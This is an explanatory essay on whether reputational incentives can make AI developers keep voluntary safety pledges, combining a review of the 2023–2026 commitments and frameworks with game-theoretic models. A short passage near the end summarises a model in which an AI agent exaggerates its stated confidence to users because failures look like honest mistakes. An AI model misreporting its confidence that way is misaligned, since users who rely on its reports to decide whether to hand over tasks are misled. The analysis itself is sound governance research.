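# Reputational Incentives for AI Developers to Keep Voluntary Safety Commitments

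## Safety pledges by AI developers and how reputation might enforce them

A safety pledge is a voluntary public commitment by a company that builds AI models to address their dangers, for example by testing them before release, guarding them against theft, or withholding them if they prove too dangerous. Nearly all of these pledges date from 2023 or later. A few governments have since written parts of them into law, but many are still not legally enforceable. Reputation is the most commonly suggested reason a company would keep such a pledge. A company that breaks one may lose customers, investors, staff or the goodwill of governments, and the fear of those losses may be enough to make it comply.

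### What the pledges say

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had agreed to eight commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Some are fairly concrete. The companies agreed to "red-team" major new models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it could do, with particular attention to biological weapons and hacking. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant new model and to protect their unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone with a copy can run. Other commitments are so loose that it is hard to imagine an AI company breaching them, such as the promise to support AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

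The July commitments that mention particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation took over. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Under the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a model instead counts if it is more powerful than the signatory's own best. The change matters because a company trailing the leaders could have released model after model without ever meeting the July definition.

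The 2023 commitments did not specify how red-teaming results would affect the decision to deploy a model, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. A company could run the tests, find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) noted that the commitments also did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

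The next round of pledges, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, went further. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 organisations had agreed to them. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. If safeguards could not bring the risk back under the threshold, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

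That is a much stronger promise, at least on paper, but it has two exceptions. Signatories may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they need not disclose anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company itself initially decides whether a disclosure would be disproportionate.

### Safety frameworks and the if-then form

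A safety framework is a developer's published document saying which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. The first appeared in September 2023, before Seoul, and by December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and it introduced the concept.)

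The core of these pledges is the if-then commitment: if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguards Y in place, delaying the model if necessary. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, gives an example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024). The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who would have a chance of success above, say, 10 percent with the model's help. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such coaching, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model, or even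 keep it.

Real frameworks follow this pattern to varying degrees. Of the twelve that METR compared, eleven include measures to secure model weights, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) shows that the required responses to high risk also differ. Meta's framework requires development to stop if a risk is "critical", while NVIDIA's highest risk score requires a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, which could be the company's own AI ethics committee.

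Developers also revise their frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from September 2023 onwards. A developer that finds a pledge inconvenient can therefore either breach it, by departing from it while it still stands, or revise the text. Revisions can strengthen a pledge as well as weaken it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy included a commitment to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company dropped that pledge in February 2026. The company made the change openly and gave reasons, and an audience that would punish a breach may well tolerate a revision.

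### What an outsider can check

Audiences can respond only to what they find out, and pledges differ enormously in how much of that there is.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept a promise to publish a document by a certain date. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by late 2025. Four of them (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) were among the original 16 signatories, so their deadline had passed months before. Some cases are less clear. IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices, and whether these count is a matter of opinion.

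Promises to run safety tests are harder to enforce through reputation because outsiders can see that a company has published results but can't easily see how hard it tried. A model that seems harmless may show a dangerous ability when someone prompts it differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools, so a careless test can produce a reassuring report that looks much like the report from a thorough one. Even honest testing doesn't always establish how dangerous a model is. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models can do most of the tasks in quick tests. The company therefore can't confidently claim that the risk is low, but the tests are too weak to establish that it is high.

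A pledge to let an outside body test a system is easier to enforce through reputation, because that body knows whether it has received access. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute almost certainly knew this already, but the public depended on a journalist to find out.

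Outsiders can see even less of how well a company protects its model weights. Good security consists of many separate practices, and a failure in one can undo the rest. If a company neglects some of them and is lucky, outsiders will see no sign of it. The public may first learn of a security failure when the weights are stolen, and perhaps not even then, since thieves don't usually announce their thefts.

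A pledge to spend a specific share of computing power on safety research is hard to verify, because only the developer has the records and it also decides which work counts as safety research. Without an audit, outsiders must rely mostly on what employees choose to tell them.

A pledge to pause development may be the hardest for reputation to enforce. People notice if a company releases a product it had promised to withhold. But training and internal use happen in private, and a promise to pause them usually depends on a test that the developer runs and interprets itself. If the developer never declares that a model has crossed the threshold for pausing, outsiders won't know that it should have paused.

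The public can depend on a company's own disclosures even when the company appears to keep its promise. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its framework. It said it was tightening security and pausing internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. This response followed the if-then form, but the public knew about the test result and the pause only from OpenAI.

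Loose wording makes safety pledges even harder to enforce through reputation. In a framework passage that Karnofsky quotes in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Google DeepMind says that if a model reaches a threshold before safeguards are ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold "or implement additional protocols". The company could therefore continue under additional protocols without breaking its pledge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study of twelve frameworks, found that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether companies have kept them. More recent frameworks are fuller, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), they still have "weak teeth", and some lack numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

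Reputation may be least effective at enforcing the promises that might make models safer, such as securing model weights and stopping development in time, because outsiders are least able to check them. Publishing a document is easier to check but does not by itself make any model safer.

### The restaurant and its passing customers

Economists have a standard way of thinking about promises that nobody can enforce. Every evening, for example, a restaurant owner chooses between taking care in the kitchen and cutting corners, while new customers choose between the expensive menu and something cheap without first seeing into the kitchen. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, analyses a game with this structure.

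If the restaurant opened for one night only, the owner would cut corners, because doing so saves money whatever the customers order. The customers would expect this and order the cheap dish. Both sides would have preferred careful cooking at the full price.

If the restaurant stays open for years, the owner becomes a long-run player, who weighs future payoffs when acting now. Each customer is a short-run player, who orders based on what they currently believe about the kitchen, without considering how the order will affect the owner's later behaviour. Even so, if tomorrow's customers hear that the owner cut corners tonight, the owner will lose their full-price orders, and a patient owner may decide that the saving isn't worth it.

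Low expectations can also sustain themselves. If customers expect bad food, the owner has no reason to surprise them, and this can go on indefinitely. Doubt about what sort of person the owner is can change this. Suppose customers think there is some chance, perhaps a tiny one, that the owner would never cut corners. Game theorists call such a person a commitment type. An ordinary owner can then profit by imitating one, since every well-cooked meal makes customers more inclined to believe that the owner is a commitment type. Mailath reports that a sufficiently patient firm can count on doing nearly as well this way as if it could bind itself to high effort in advance. The less likely customers think the commitment type is, the more patient the firm must be.

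Imperfect monitoring also complicates enforcement by reputation, because the audience sees only noisy signs of what the long-run player did. Restaurant customers, for example, taste the meal but don't see it being cooked, and a careful kitchen sometimes sends out a bad dish while a sloppy one sends out a good one.

Hygiene is harder for customers to judge than taste, since they generally learn nothing about a dirty kitchen until somebody falls ill. Jin and Leslie, in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, studied inspections in Los Angeles, where customers hardly ever saw the scores until 1998. Chain restaurants, which share a name and so have more to lose, were cleaner than independent ones. Franchisees bear only part of the damage when they harm the chain's reputation, and their branches scored about a point lower out of 100 than branches the chain ran itself. So reputation had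 an effect, but about three-quarters of the city's restaurants still fell short of what would later earn an A.

### From the kitchen to the AI developer

In the AI version, the developer is the long-run player, and keeping the pledge takes the place of careful cooking. The developer's audiences take the place of the customers. They include any group whose response to its safety record can help or hurt it: customers, investors, employees and regulators. A commitment type would be a developer that holds back a lucrative model simply because it said it would. Outsiders, and quite possibly insiders, can't be sure whether a given company is this type. The noisy signs include published test reports, findings by outside testers, leaks and accidents.

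The table ranks the four possible outcomes, using the order of payoffs in Mailath's game.

| | Audience trusts the developer | Audience distrusts the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer keeps the pledge** | The developer pays for safety and enjoys goodwill (its second-best outcome). The audience gets what it hoped for (its best). | The developer pays for safety and gets no credit (its worst). The audience is wary without need (its second-best). |
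| **Developer breaks the pledge** | The developer saves the cost, or launches sooner, and keeps the goodwill (its best). The audience has misplaced its trust (its worst). | The developer saves the cost but faces a wary audience (its third-best). The audience has at least protected itself (its third-best). |

A developer whose audiences trust it can move from the top left to the bottom left by breaking its pledge. The temptation is its gain from doing so in that one period. If its audiences find out, it moves to the bottom right and loses the value of trust, which is the difference between the top left and the bottom right, in every period until they forgive it. According to the reputational argument, a developer that expects to deal with the same audiences for years will give up the temptation today to keep receiving the value of trust.

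The restaurant analogy is imperfect. A diner pays for his own bad meal, but the people harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have bought anything from the developer. The developer's customers may be glad that the model came out early, in which case the bottom left is not their worst outcome and they have no grievance to act on. However, regulators and employees, unlike one-time diners, can act with the company's future conduct in mind, for example by drafting a law or resigning in public, and that might make them better enforcers.

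### What the evidence has to settle

How much protection reputation gives therefore depends partly on what outsiders can see. If the public rarely sees signs of a breach, or if companies that kept their word look much like companies that didn't, outsiders have little evidence on which to base a company's reputation. Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks remain limited, partly because public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists.

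Whether reputation can enforce a pledge also depends on how far ahead the developer values future payoffs. A restaurant owner expects to be in business next year, but a developer that believes the race for advanced AI will soon be over has less time to benefit from being trusted and more to gain from getting there first. Karnofsky, who advocates if-then commitments, wrote in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper that one should not expect voluntary pledges to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run.

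Finally, reputational enforcement depends on who responds to a breach and whether their response harms the developer. Even a widely known breach does the developer little harm if customers keep buying, investors keep investing, employees stay and regulators do not act.

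## Theory: when reputation can deter a broken pledge

The restaurant owner weighs one evening's saving against the future business it puts at risk. A developer with an inconvenient pledge makes the same comparison, and a little algebra shows how large the gain from breaking the pledge can be before concern for reputation no longer deters it.

### When every breach comes to light

Suppose time is divided into periods, each perhaps as long as the time between two major model releases. Trust is worth v to the developer in each period, and breaking a pledge brings a one-off gain of g, the temptation. A payoff next period is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a patient developer.

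The best case for reputation is perfect monitoring, where audiences learn of every breach at once and never suspect a developer that kept its word. Suppose also that they never forgive a breach. A developer that always keeps its pledge then collects v in every period, which is worth v + δv + δ²v + …, or v/(1−δ). A developer that breaks it today collects v + g and nothing afterwards. Keeping the pledge is at least as good if

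g ≤ δv/(1−δ)

With v = 1 and δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9, so reputation can deter a breach that gains up to nine times the value of one period of trust. In Mailath's version of the restaurant, the owner earns 2 a night from cooking carefully at full price, 3 from cutting corners at full price, and 1 from cutting corners when customers order the cheap dish. So g = 3 − 2 = 1 and v = 2 − 1 = 1, and the condition holds if δ is at least 1/2.

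Permanent distrust doesn't require anyone to act against their own interest. Once nobody trusts the developer, it gains nothing by keeping the pledge, so it stops keeping it, and the audiences are right to distrust it. Lasting trust and lasting distrust are both equilibria, meaning that no one can gain by changing their own behaviour alone. Mailath shows that when δ is at least 1/2, the restaurant game has an equilibrium for every average payoff between 1 (customers never trust the owner) and 2 (they always do). Meeting the condition therefore makes it possible for reputation to work but doesn't guarantee it.

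### When audiences see only noisy signs

Now suppose that audiences can't see whether the developer kept its pledge. They see only an occasional public flag, such as a leak or a bad result from an outside tester. A breach produces a flag with probability p, the detection rate. A developer that kept its pledge still draws a flag with probability q, the false-alarm rate. As before, a flag ends trust for good.

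Let V be the total value of being trusted for a developer that means to keep its pledge. It earns v now, and with probability 1−q it is still trusted next period, when it faces the same prospect again. So

V = v + δ(1−q)V, which gives V = v/(1−δ(1−q))

A breach brings in g today and raises the chance of losing V from q to p. Since next period's V is worth δV today, the developer keeps its pledge if

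g ≤ δ(p−q)V

A developer that plans to break its pledge in every period, and not just once, faces exactly the same condition.

If p = 0.3 and q = 0.05, with v = 1 and δ = 0.9 as before, V is about 6.90, and the largest temptation that reputation deters falls from 9 to about 1.55. The values of p and q are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for AI pledges.

Most of that fall comes from missed breaches. With p = 0.3 and no false alarms, the limit would be 2.70. False alarms account for the rest, partly because they make a flag weaker evidence of a breach, and partly because a good reputation is worth less if even an honest developer will probably lose it sooner or later. Over ten periods, a developer that never breaks its word has a 40 percent chance of being flagged at least once.

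The audience's anger affects the formula only through v, the value of trust. The other factor is the gap between p and q. If the two are equal, reputation doesn't deter a breach however angry the audience is, because the developer is as likely to be punished for keeping its pledge as for breaking it. At these values, catching more breaches helps more than reducing false alarms. Doubling the detection rate to 0.6 would raise the limit from 1.55 to 3.41, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it only to 2.02.

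The gap between p and q varies widely across pledges. For a promise to publish a framework by a given date, p is close to 1 and q is close to 0. For a promise to pause internal training, a breach may hardly raise the chance of a flag. If p were 0.08 and q stayed at 0.05, the limit would be about 0.19. The temptation to break this promise is probably also larger, since a company gains far more by continuing to train a leading model than by failing to post a document. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company openly revises its pledge to avoid a breach.

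### When the race may end

So far, the developer has expected to deal with its audiences indefinitely. Now suppose that the race for advanced AI has a probability h of ending in each period, and that a good reputation is worth nothing once it ends. Next period's trust then matters only if the race is still going, so δ(1−h) replaces δ in every formula. If h = 0.3, the race lasts a little over three periods on average, and a discount factor of 0.9 falls to 0.63.

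| What audiences see | Largest temptation deterred, no end to the race | Largest temptation deterred, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach, no false alarms | 9.00 | 1.70 |
| 30% of breaches, no false alarms | 2.70 | 0.51 |
| 30% of breaches, 5% false alarms | 1.55 | 0.39 |

A short horizon weakens deterrence about as much as poor monitoring does. Together they cut the limit from 9 to 0.39, so even a breach worth half a period of trust would tempt a developer. Better monitoring can't fully make up for a short horizon. If h is 0.3, reputation can't deter a breach with a temptation of 2, even when outsiders see everything.

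A developer acts on its own estimate of h. A company whose leaders are convinced that the race will be over in two years will behave as though h is high, even if they are wrong.

Trust could still be valuable after the race, since a winner would presumably want customers and a tolerable relationship with its government. If so, h = 0.3 overstates the loss. Growth could also make reputation a stronger deterrent. If the value of trust rose by 20 percent each period, as it might in a fast-growing industry, the two limits for h = 0.3 would rise from 1.70 and 0.39 to about 3.10 and 0.67, measured against today's v. But the temptation to break a pledge may well grow along with the business, in which case growth would help less.

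A prize for winning the race is a separate problem, because it raises the temptation itself. Suppose the prize is worth W and a breach raises the developer's chance of winning it by Δ. If the breach would have been worth g₀ anyway, through lower costs or earlier sales, the temptation is now

g = g₀ + ΔW

Suppose g₀ = 1 and the prize is worth 20 periods of trust. If skipping a safety test raises the chance of winning by five percentage points, g rises from 1 to 2. With noisy monitoring and no end to the race, reputation would deter the breach without the prize (1 is below 1.55) but not with it (2 is above it). A large enough prize can make a breach worthwhile even if the breach improves the odds only slightly and victory remains unlikely.

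A prize could conceivably make reputation a stronger deterrent if the developer needed trust to win it. For example, a government might reserve its largest computing sites for companies with good safety records. Part of the prize would then belong in v. Simulations of AI races let the length of the race and the odds of winning depend on what rivals do, whereas here both are fixed.

Temptation also varies from one period to the next. *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) studies trust in this setting. A developer that follows the conditions above will keep its pledge when the temptation is below the limit and break it when the temptation exceeds the limit. Ten years of resisting small temptations is therefore weak evidence of what it will do with a model worth a hundred times as much.

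### Learning what kind of developer it is

An uncertain end makes the future count for less, but a known end can remove the incentive to protect a reputation altogether. The classic illustration is a puzzle by the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store with branches in many towns. In each town in turn, a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. Starting a price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, but it might scare off rivals in the remaining towns. In the last town, the chain has no future rivals to scare off, so it won't fight. The last rival knows this and enters. Fighting in the second-last town is therefore pointless too, because it can't deter the last rival. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain never fights and every rival enters.

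Something similar would happen to a developer if everyone knew which model would be the last one that mattered. The developer would break its pledge for that model. Its audiences would expect this regardless of its record, so it would have no reason to keep the pledge for the model before that. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier model, back to the present one.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that the unravelling stops if rivals think there is even a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers to fight. An ordinary chain will then fight too in the early towns, because the first time it gives way, everyone will know it is ordinary.

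Even a small chance that the chain is strong can deter rivals. Suppose a rival gains as much from peaceful entry as it loses in a price war. It will enter only if it thinks the chain is at least as likely to give way as to fight. If the chain then fights, rivals' estimate of the probability that it is strong must at least double. Starting from one in a thousand, the estimate can double only about ten times before it reaches one. So rivals stay out when more than ten towns remain. A developer could benefit in the same way if others suspect, even faintly, that it is committed to its pledge.

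The doubt fades in the last few towns, though, where the ordinary chain sometimes gives way and rivals start to enter. If models become more dangerous as the race goes on, reputation would help keep safety pledges in place while the stakes were modest, but its effect would weaken for the most dangerous models.

Doubt about a player's type also cannot make up for impatience. Kreps and Wilson find that an ordinary chain gives way at the first challenge if its discount factor is below 1/(a+1), where a is what it earns from an uncontested market and the cost of one fight is 1. Setting g = 1 and v = a in the condition for perfect monitoring gives the same threshold.

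Milgrom and Roberts (1982) independently built a model in which a firm rationally starts a costly price war against a rival even though driving out that rival isn't profitable in itself. Kreps and Wilson also credit Paul Milgrom with the observation that a chain still has a reputation to protect when every rival knows it is weak, if each is unsure whether the others know. Likewise, a developer might behave well in front of a cynical regulator to keep the trust of less cynical customers.

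In the chain-store game everyone sees every fight, but audiences for safety pledges have to learn from noisy signs. Bayes' rule shows how quickly they can. Suppose an audience thinks a developer is equally likely to be a commitment type or a habitual breaker. In each period, a flag suggesting a broken pledge appears with probability 5 percent for the commitment type and 30 percent for the breaker. After a period without a flag, the probability that the developer is a commitment type is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58. After a flag it is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14. At these rates, a developer loses its reputation faster than it builds one, and needs six clean periods to make up for one flag.

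If a more sceptical audience starts with a probability of 1 percent, a developer that always keeps its pledge needs roughly 23 periods to raise it to 50 percent, allowing for occasional false alarms. With h = 0.3, fewer than one race in 3,000 lasts that long.

The guarantee that a patient restaurant can do nearly as well as if it had bound itself in advance also holds when customers observe its conduct imperfectly. *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) proves this for audiences that can eventually tell good conduct from bad by its results, extending Fudenberg and Levine's 1989 result for conduct that everyone can observe.

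Mailath gives the intuition for the simplest case, where customers see everything. Suppose they expect an ordinary restaurant to cut corners on a particular night, so they order the cheap dish. If the owner cooks carefully anyway, the owner earns nothing that night, but customers conclude that the restaurant never cuts corners and order at full price from then on. An owner who always cooks carefully therefore loses at most one night's earnings, so the average payoff is at least 2δ. On the scale where 1 means never trusted and 2 means always trusted, that is 1.8 when δ is 0.9. When the prospect of a race ending lowers δ to 0.63, the guaranteed payoff falls to 1.26, and when δ is below 0.5, it is less than the payoff from never being trusted.

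A developer therefore earns the most credit for keeping a pledge that everyone expected it to break. Holding back a mediocre model that nobody wanted to buy shows little about a developer's commitment to its pledges.

With noisy monitoring, the customers can be wrong for more than one night, but the evidence can surprise them only a limited number of times before they are convinced. That limit depends on how noisy the signals are and how sceptical the customers were to begin with, not on how patient the owner is. Waiting for them to be convinced is therefore worthwhile only for a patient owner.

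### Punishment and learning are different mechanisms

People use "reputation" for both of the mechanisms described so far, which differ in what audiences know about the developer. In the punishment version, audiences know the developer is an ordinary company that will break its pledge if it gains by doing so. They trust it because they know it would lose their trust by cheating. In the learning version, audiences are unsure what kind of company the developer is and update their opinion as evidence comes in.

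The two versions differ most clearly in what a flag means. In the punishment version with noise, an ordinary developer that faces the right incentives never breaks its pledge, so every flag is a false alarm and everybody knows it. Audiences must still withdraw their trust, because the developer would start breaking its pledge if they ignored flags. In the learning version, a flag is evidence about the developer, so audiences react to it because it changes their opinion.

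Whether audiences are learning about a developer or punishing it affects what the developer can do after an incident. A convincing explanation should help if audiences are learning. If they are punishing, accepting good explanations is dangerous because a company that had cheated would offer one too. Punishment also requires audiences to share an understanding of what counts as a breach and what happens next. Mailath points out that in this version, past conduct affects future trust in some equilibria but not in others. Such a shared understanding is probably rare for AI pledges because many are loosely worded.

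Learning also requires an audience that sees at least some chance that the developer is better than an ordinary company. If audiences are certain that no AI company would sacrifice a lucrative model to keep a promise, good behaviour can't change their minds. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) relaxes this requirement. In its model, every type of seller would gain by betraying its buyers, and the buyers are unsure only how much. Their uncertainty affects the best payoff a seller can reach only through the smallest gain they think possible. So audiences needn't believe that a developer might put its promises above profit, but it helps if they think it might have little to gain from a breach.

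### Forgiveness and its price

Permanent distrust is wasteful when flags of broken pledges are often false. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for cartels. Members see the market price but not one another's sales, and the price may be low because someone cheated or because demand was weak. A cartel that broke up for good at the first low price wouldn't last long. Members can instead respond with a temporary price war and then resume cooperating.

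The same approach works for pledges. With the earlier figures (v = 1, δ = 0.9, p = 0.3, q = 0.05) and a temptation of 1, audiences must withdraw their trust for at least eight periods after a flag to deter a breach. With eight periods, an honest developer's position is worth 7.96, compared with 6.90 when distrust is permanent.

But forgiveness weakens deterrence. Deterring a temptation of 1.5 would take 29 periods of distrust, and only permanent distrust can deter a temptation at the limit of 1.55. In a race that lasts about three periods on average, even an eight-period punishment is effectively permanent, so there is little room for leniency.

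Audiences could also react only to larger signs of trouble. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated marketplace where AI agents write product listings and the platform sees only customer complaints. Satisfied customers sometimes complain by mistake, so penalising every complaint also hurts honest sellers. The platform can avoid this by ignoring complaints up to the usual level of error. The simulation also assumes that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so the platform penalises sellers more harshly as their reputation rises. If outsiders also scrutinise trusted developers less, p is lowest for the companies with the most trust to abuse.

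Some developers may not try to win trust back. Levine (2021) describes a reputation trap, in which a player with a bad reputation behaves dishonestly and so keeps it. A sufficiently patient player escapes the trap, but for an intermediate range of patience the trap is the only equilibrium. Punishing a developer severely could leave it with no reason to behave well afterwards.

### Why a good name can wear out

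A developer that convinces its audiences that it is careful may not stay careful. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2002), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, the working paper behind their 2004 article, proved that under noisy monitoring a player can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that goes against its own interests, and that its audiences eventually learn what kind of player it is.

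The reason is that a very good reputation is hard to damage. With the flag rates used above, a flag lowers an audience's confidence in the developer from 50 percent to 14 percent, but from 99 percent only to about 94 percent. One small lapse then does the developer almost no harm. It might cut a week from a testing schedule, and if the report looks thin, people will assume the problem is temporary. The developer can make the same calculation next time, and eventually the record of lapses shows that it doesn't reliably keep its pledges.

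This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee, which concerns a patient player's average payoff as calculated at the start. That average can be very high even if the player's reputation eventually collapses. Under perfect monitoring, reputations can last, because a single lapse exposes the player at once.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if audiences keep getting new reasons to doubt it. In the lecture slides *Reputation in Markets* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2024), effort likewise lasts only if a new type of firm can replace the old one. A new chief executive or owner changes an AI company in this way, giving audiences reason to watch closely again and the company reason to impress them. In a short race, however, fading reputations are probably a smaller problem than the time horizon itself, since few developers will have time to become so trusted that their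 lapses go unpunished.

### When honest testing looks bad

Reputation can also do harm. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) constructs a case in which a player's wish to look good destroys the whole value of the relationship. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the example step by step.

A mechanic examines cars, half of which need a new engine and half only a tune-up. Motorists can't tell which, and later motorists see only which repair the mechanic chose. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, and if motorists are sure of this, they hire the mechanic and get the right repair. But suppose there is a small chance that the mechanic is a crook who replaces every engine. Each new engine makes motorists more suspicious, and after enough of them in a row they stop coming. An honest mechanic who is one engine away from that point will be tempted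 to do a tune-up even on a car that needs an engine. Motorists can foresee this, so they leave before it happens. That moves the point at which they leave one engine earlier, and the same reasoning applies again. In the end, a patient, honest mechanic earns close to nothing.

Safety testing could go the same way. A developer that tests its models thoroughly will sometimes find something alarming, and if it publishes the finding, audiences may conclude that it builds dangerous models. A developer that fears this has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to choose tests that its models will pass. OpenAI was following its framework when it made its announcement about Astra's hacking ability, and if audiences hold such announcements against a developer, further ones become less likely.

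Some evidence suggests that customers behave like this. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found that vehicle owners in California were 30 percent more likely to return to an emissions inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. The owners were rewarding a convenient result, which they valued more than a careful inspection.

The mechanic's problem carries over only partly to AI developers. Ely and colleagues show that it depends on audiences being able to walk away and learning nothing more once they do, but journalists and regulators can keep watching a developer that customers have abandoned. The problem also arises only if every action that would attract customers risks looking bad, and it disappears if audiences think the player is likely enough to be committed to honesty. Letting motorists see how the repairs turned out removes the problem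 only if that information is perfectly accurate.

Taking a developer's reports at face value creates the opposite problem. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that tells a user how confident it is before the user decides whether to hand over a task. If the user assumes the agent is honest, a failure looks like an honest mistake, so the agent can safely exaggerate. Complete honesty is therefore never an equilibrium in which the reports matter, and a sufficiently short-sighted agent always exaggerates. Similarly, if everyone assumes a developer tests thoroughly, a later accident will look like bad luck.

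### When nobody knows what a clean report is worth

All these models assume that audiences know p and q, or at least know how to read the signals they get. *Reputation building under uncertain monitoring* (Deb and Ishii, 2025) drops this assumption. Its motivating example is a firm that makes environmentally friendly products and earns an eco-label for them. Some eco-labels have strict standards and others are fake, so consumers who see one don't know what to conclude.

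Suppose a careful developer passes 70 percent of its safety tests if the tests are strict and 95 percent if they are lax, while a careless developer passes 40 percent of strict tests and 70 percent of lax ones. An audience that sees a 70 percent pass rate can't tell whether the developer is careful and taking strict tests or careless and taking lax ones, and more results won't help. If the audience initially thought the careless developer and lax tests more likely, it will continue to think so.

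This breaks the usual argument for building a reputation. Deb and Ishii construct an equilibrium in which audiences never trust the player and an ordinary player, however patient, never behaves well. Good conduct wouldn't help, because audiences would mistake it for bad conduct under a different kind of monitoring. This holds even though the player might be a commitment type that always does the right thing.

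Reputation can still work if audiences think a player might be a type that also spends effort teaching them how to read the signals. In Deb and Ishii's solution, this type alternates between actions that reveal what the signals mean and the good conduct it wants to be known for. It has to keep returning to the teaching forever, though at longer and longer intervals. A patient ordinary player can then benefit by imitating this type. A developer might do something similar by giving its testers a model with a known dangerous ability and publishing whether they found that ability. This costs money and doesn't produce a safer model, but without it, audiences may not know whether a clean report is good news.

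### Four tests for an audience

Each part of the model requires something of those who are supposed to enforce a pledge. Customers, investors, employees and regulators meet these requirements to very different degrees, so it makes sense to ask four questions about each group.

The chance that a breach is detected varies by audience. A developer's engineers may know within a day that it has skipped a test, while its customers may never find out. For each audience, the gap between its own p and q matters, and that gap also depends on whether the audience can tell a real breach from a false accusation.

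Reputation can deter a developer from breaking a pledge only if the audience cares enough about the breach to withdraw its trust. Customers who are glad to have a model early may not mind, and publicizing the breach to them would then not add any deterrent.

An audience can deter a breach only if its response would hurt the developer. The value of trust is the sum of what each audience can take away. If customers account for 70 percent of that value and never react to breaches, only 30 percent is at stake, and the limit of 1.55 falls to about 0.47. A small audience can still matter if the developer can't easily replace it, so a few dozen researchers with rare skills might do more damage than a million subscribers.

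The models above mostly assume that the audience is a short-run player, which won't make a sacrifice to teach the developer a lesson. Celentani and colleagues (1996) instead study a patient player facing an opponent that is less patient but still looks ahead. Such an audience could punish a breach even at a loss to itself in order to prevent the next one, as a regulator does when it spends years on a case that costs more than any fine it will collect. It could also overlook an alarming test result because it wants developers to keep reporting such results, and Ely and Välimäki find that the mechanic's losses are avoidable when everyone has long-run objectives. But looking ahead can also make an audience lenient toward a breach, since a government that expects to need a developer's next model has a reason to forgive a pledge broken on the last one.

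## Models and experiments on development races

The formulas above leave out rivals' choices. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a race model that includes them, and several later studies extend it.

### One round of the race

Two teams race to complete W development steps. In each round, a team plays either SAFE, following precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them. Safe play costs c and moves the team forward one step. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves the team forward s steps, where s > 1. Each round, the teams also share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, B. A team that always plays unsafe has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that does so half the time runs half that risk.

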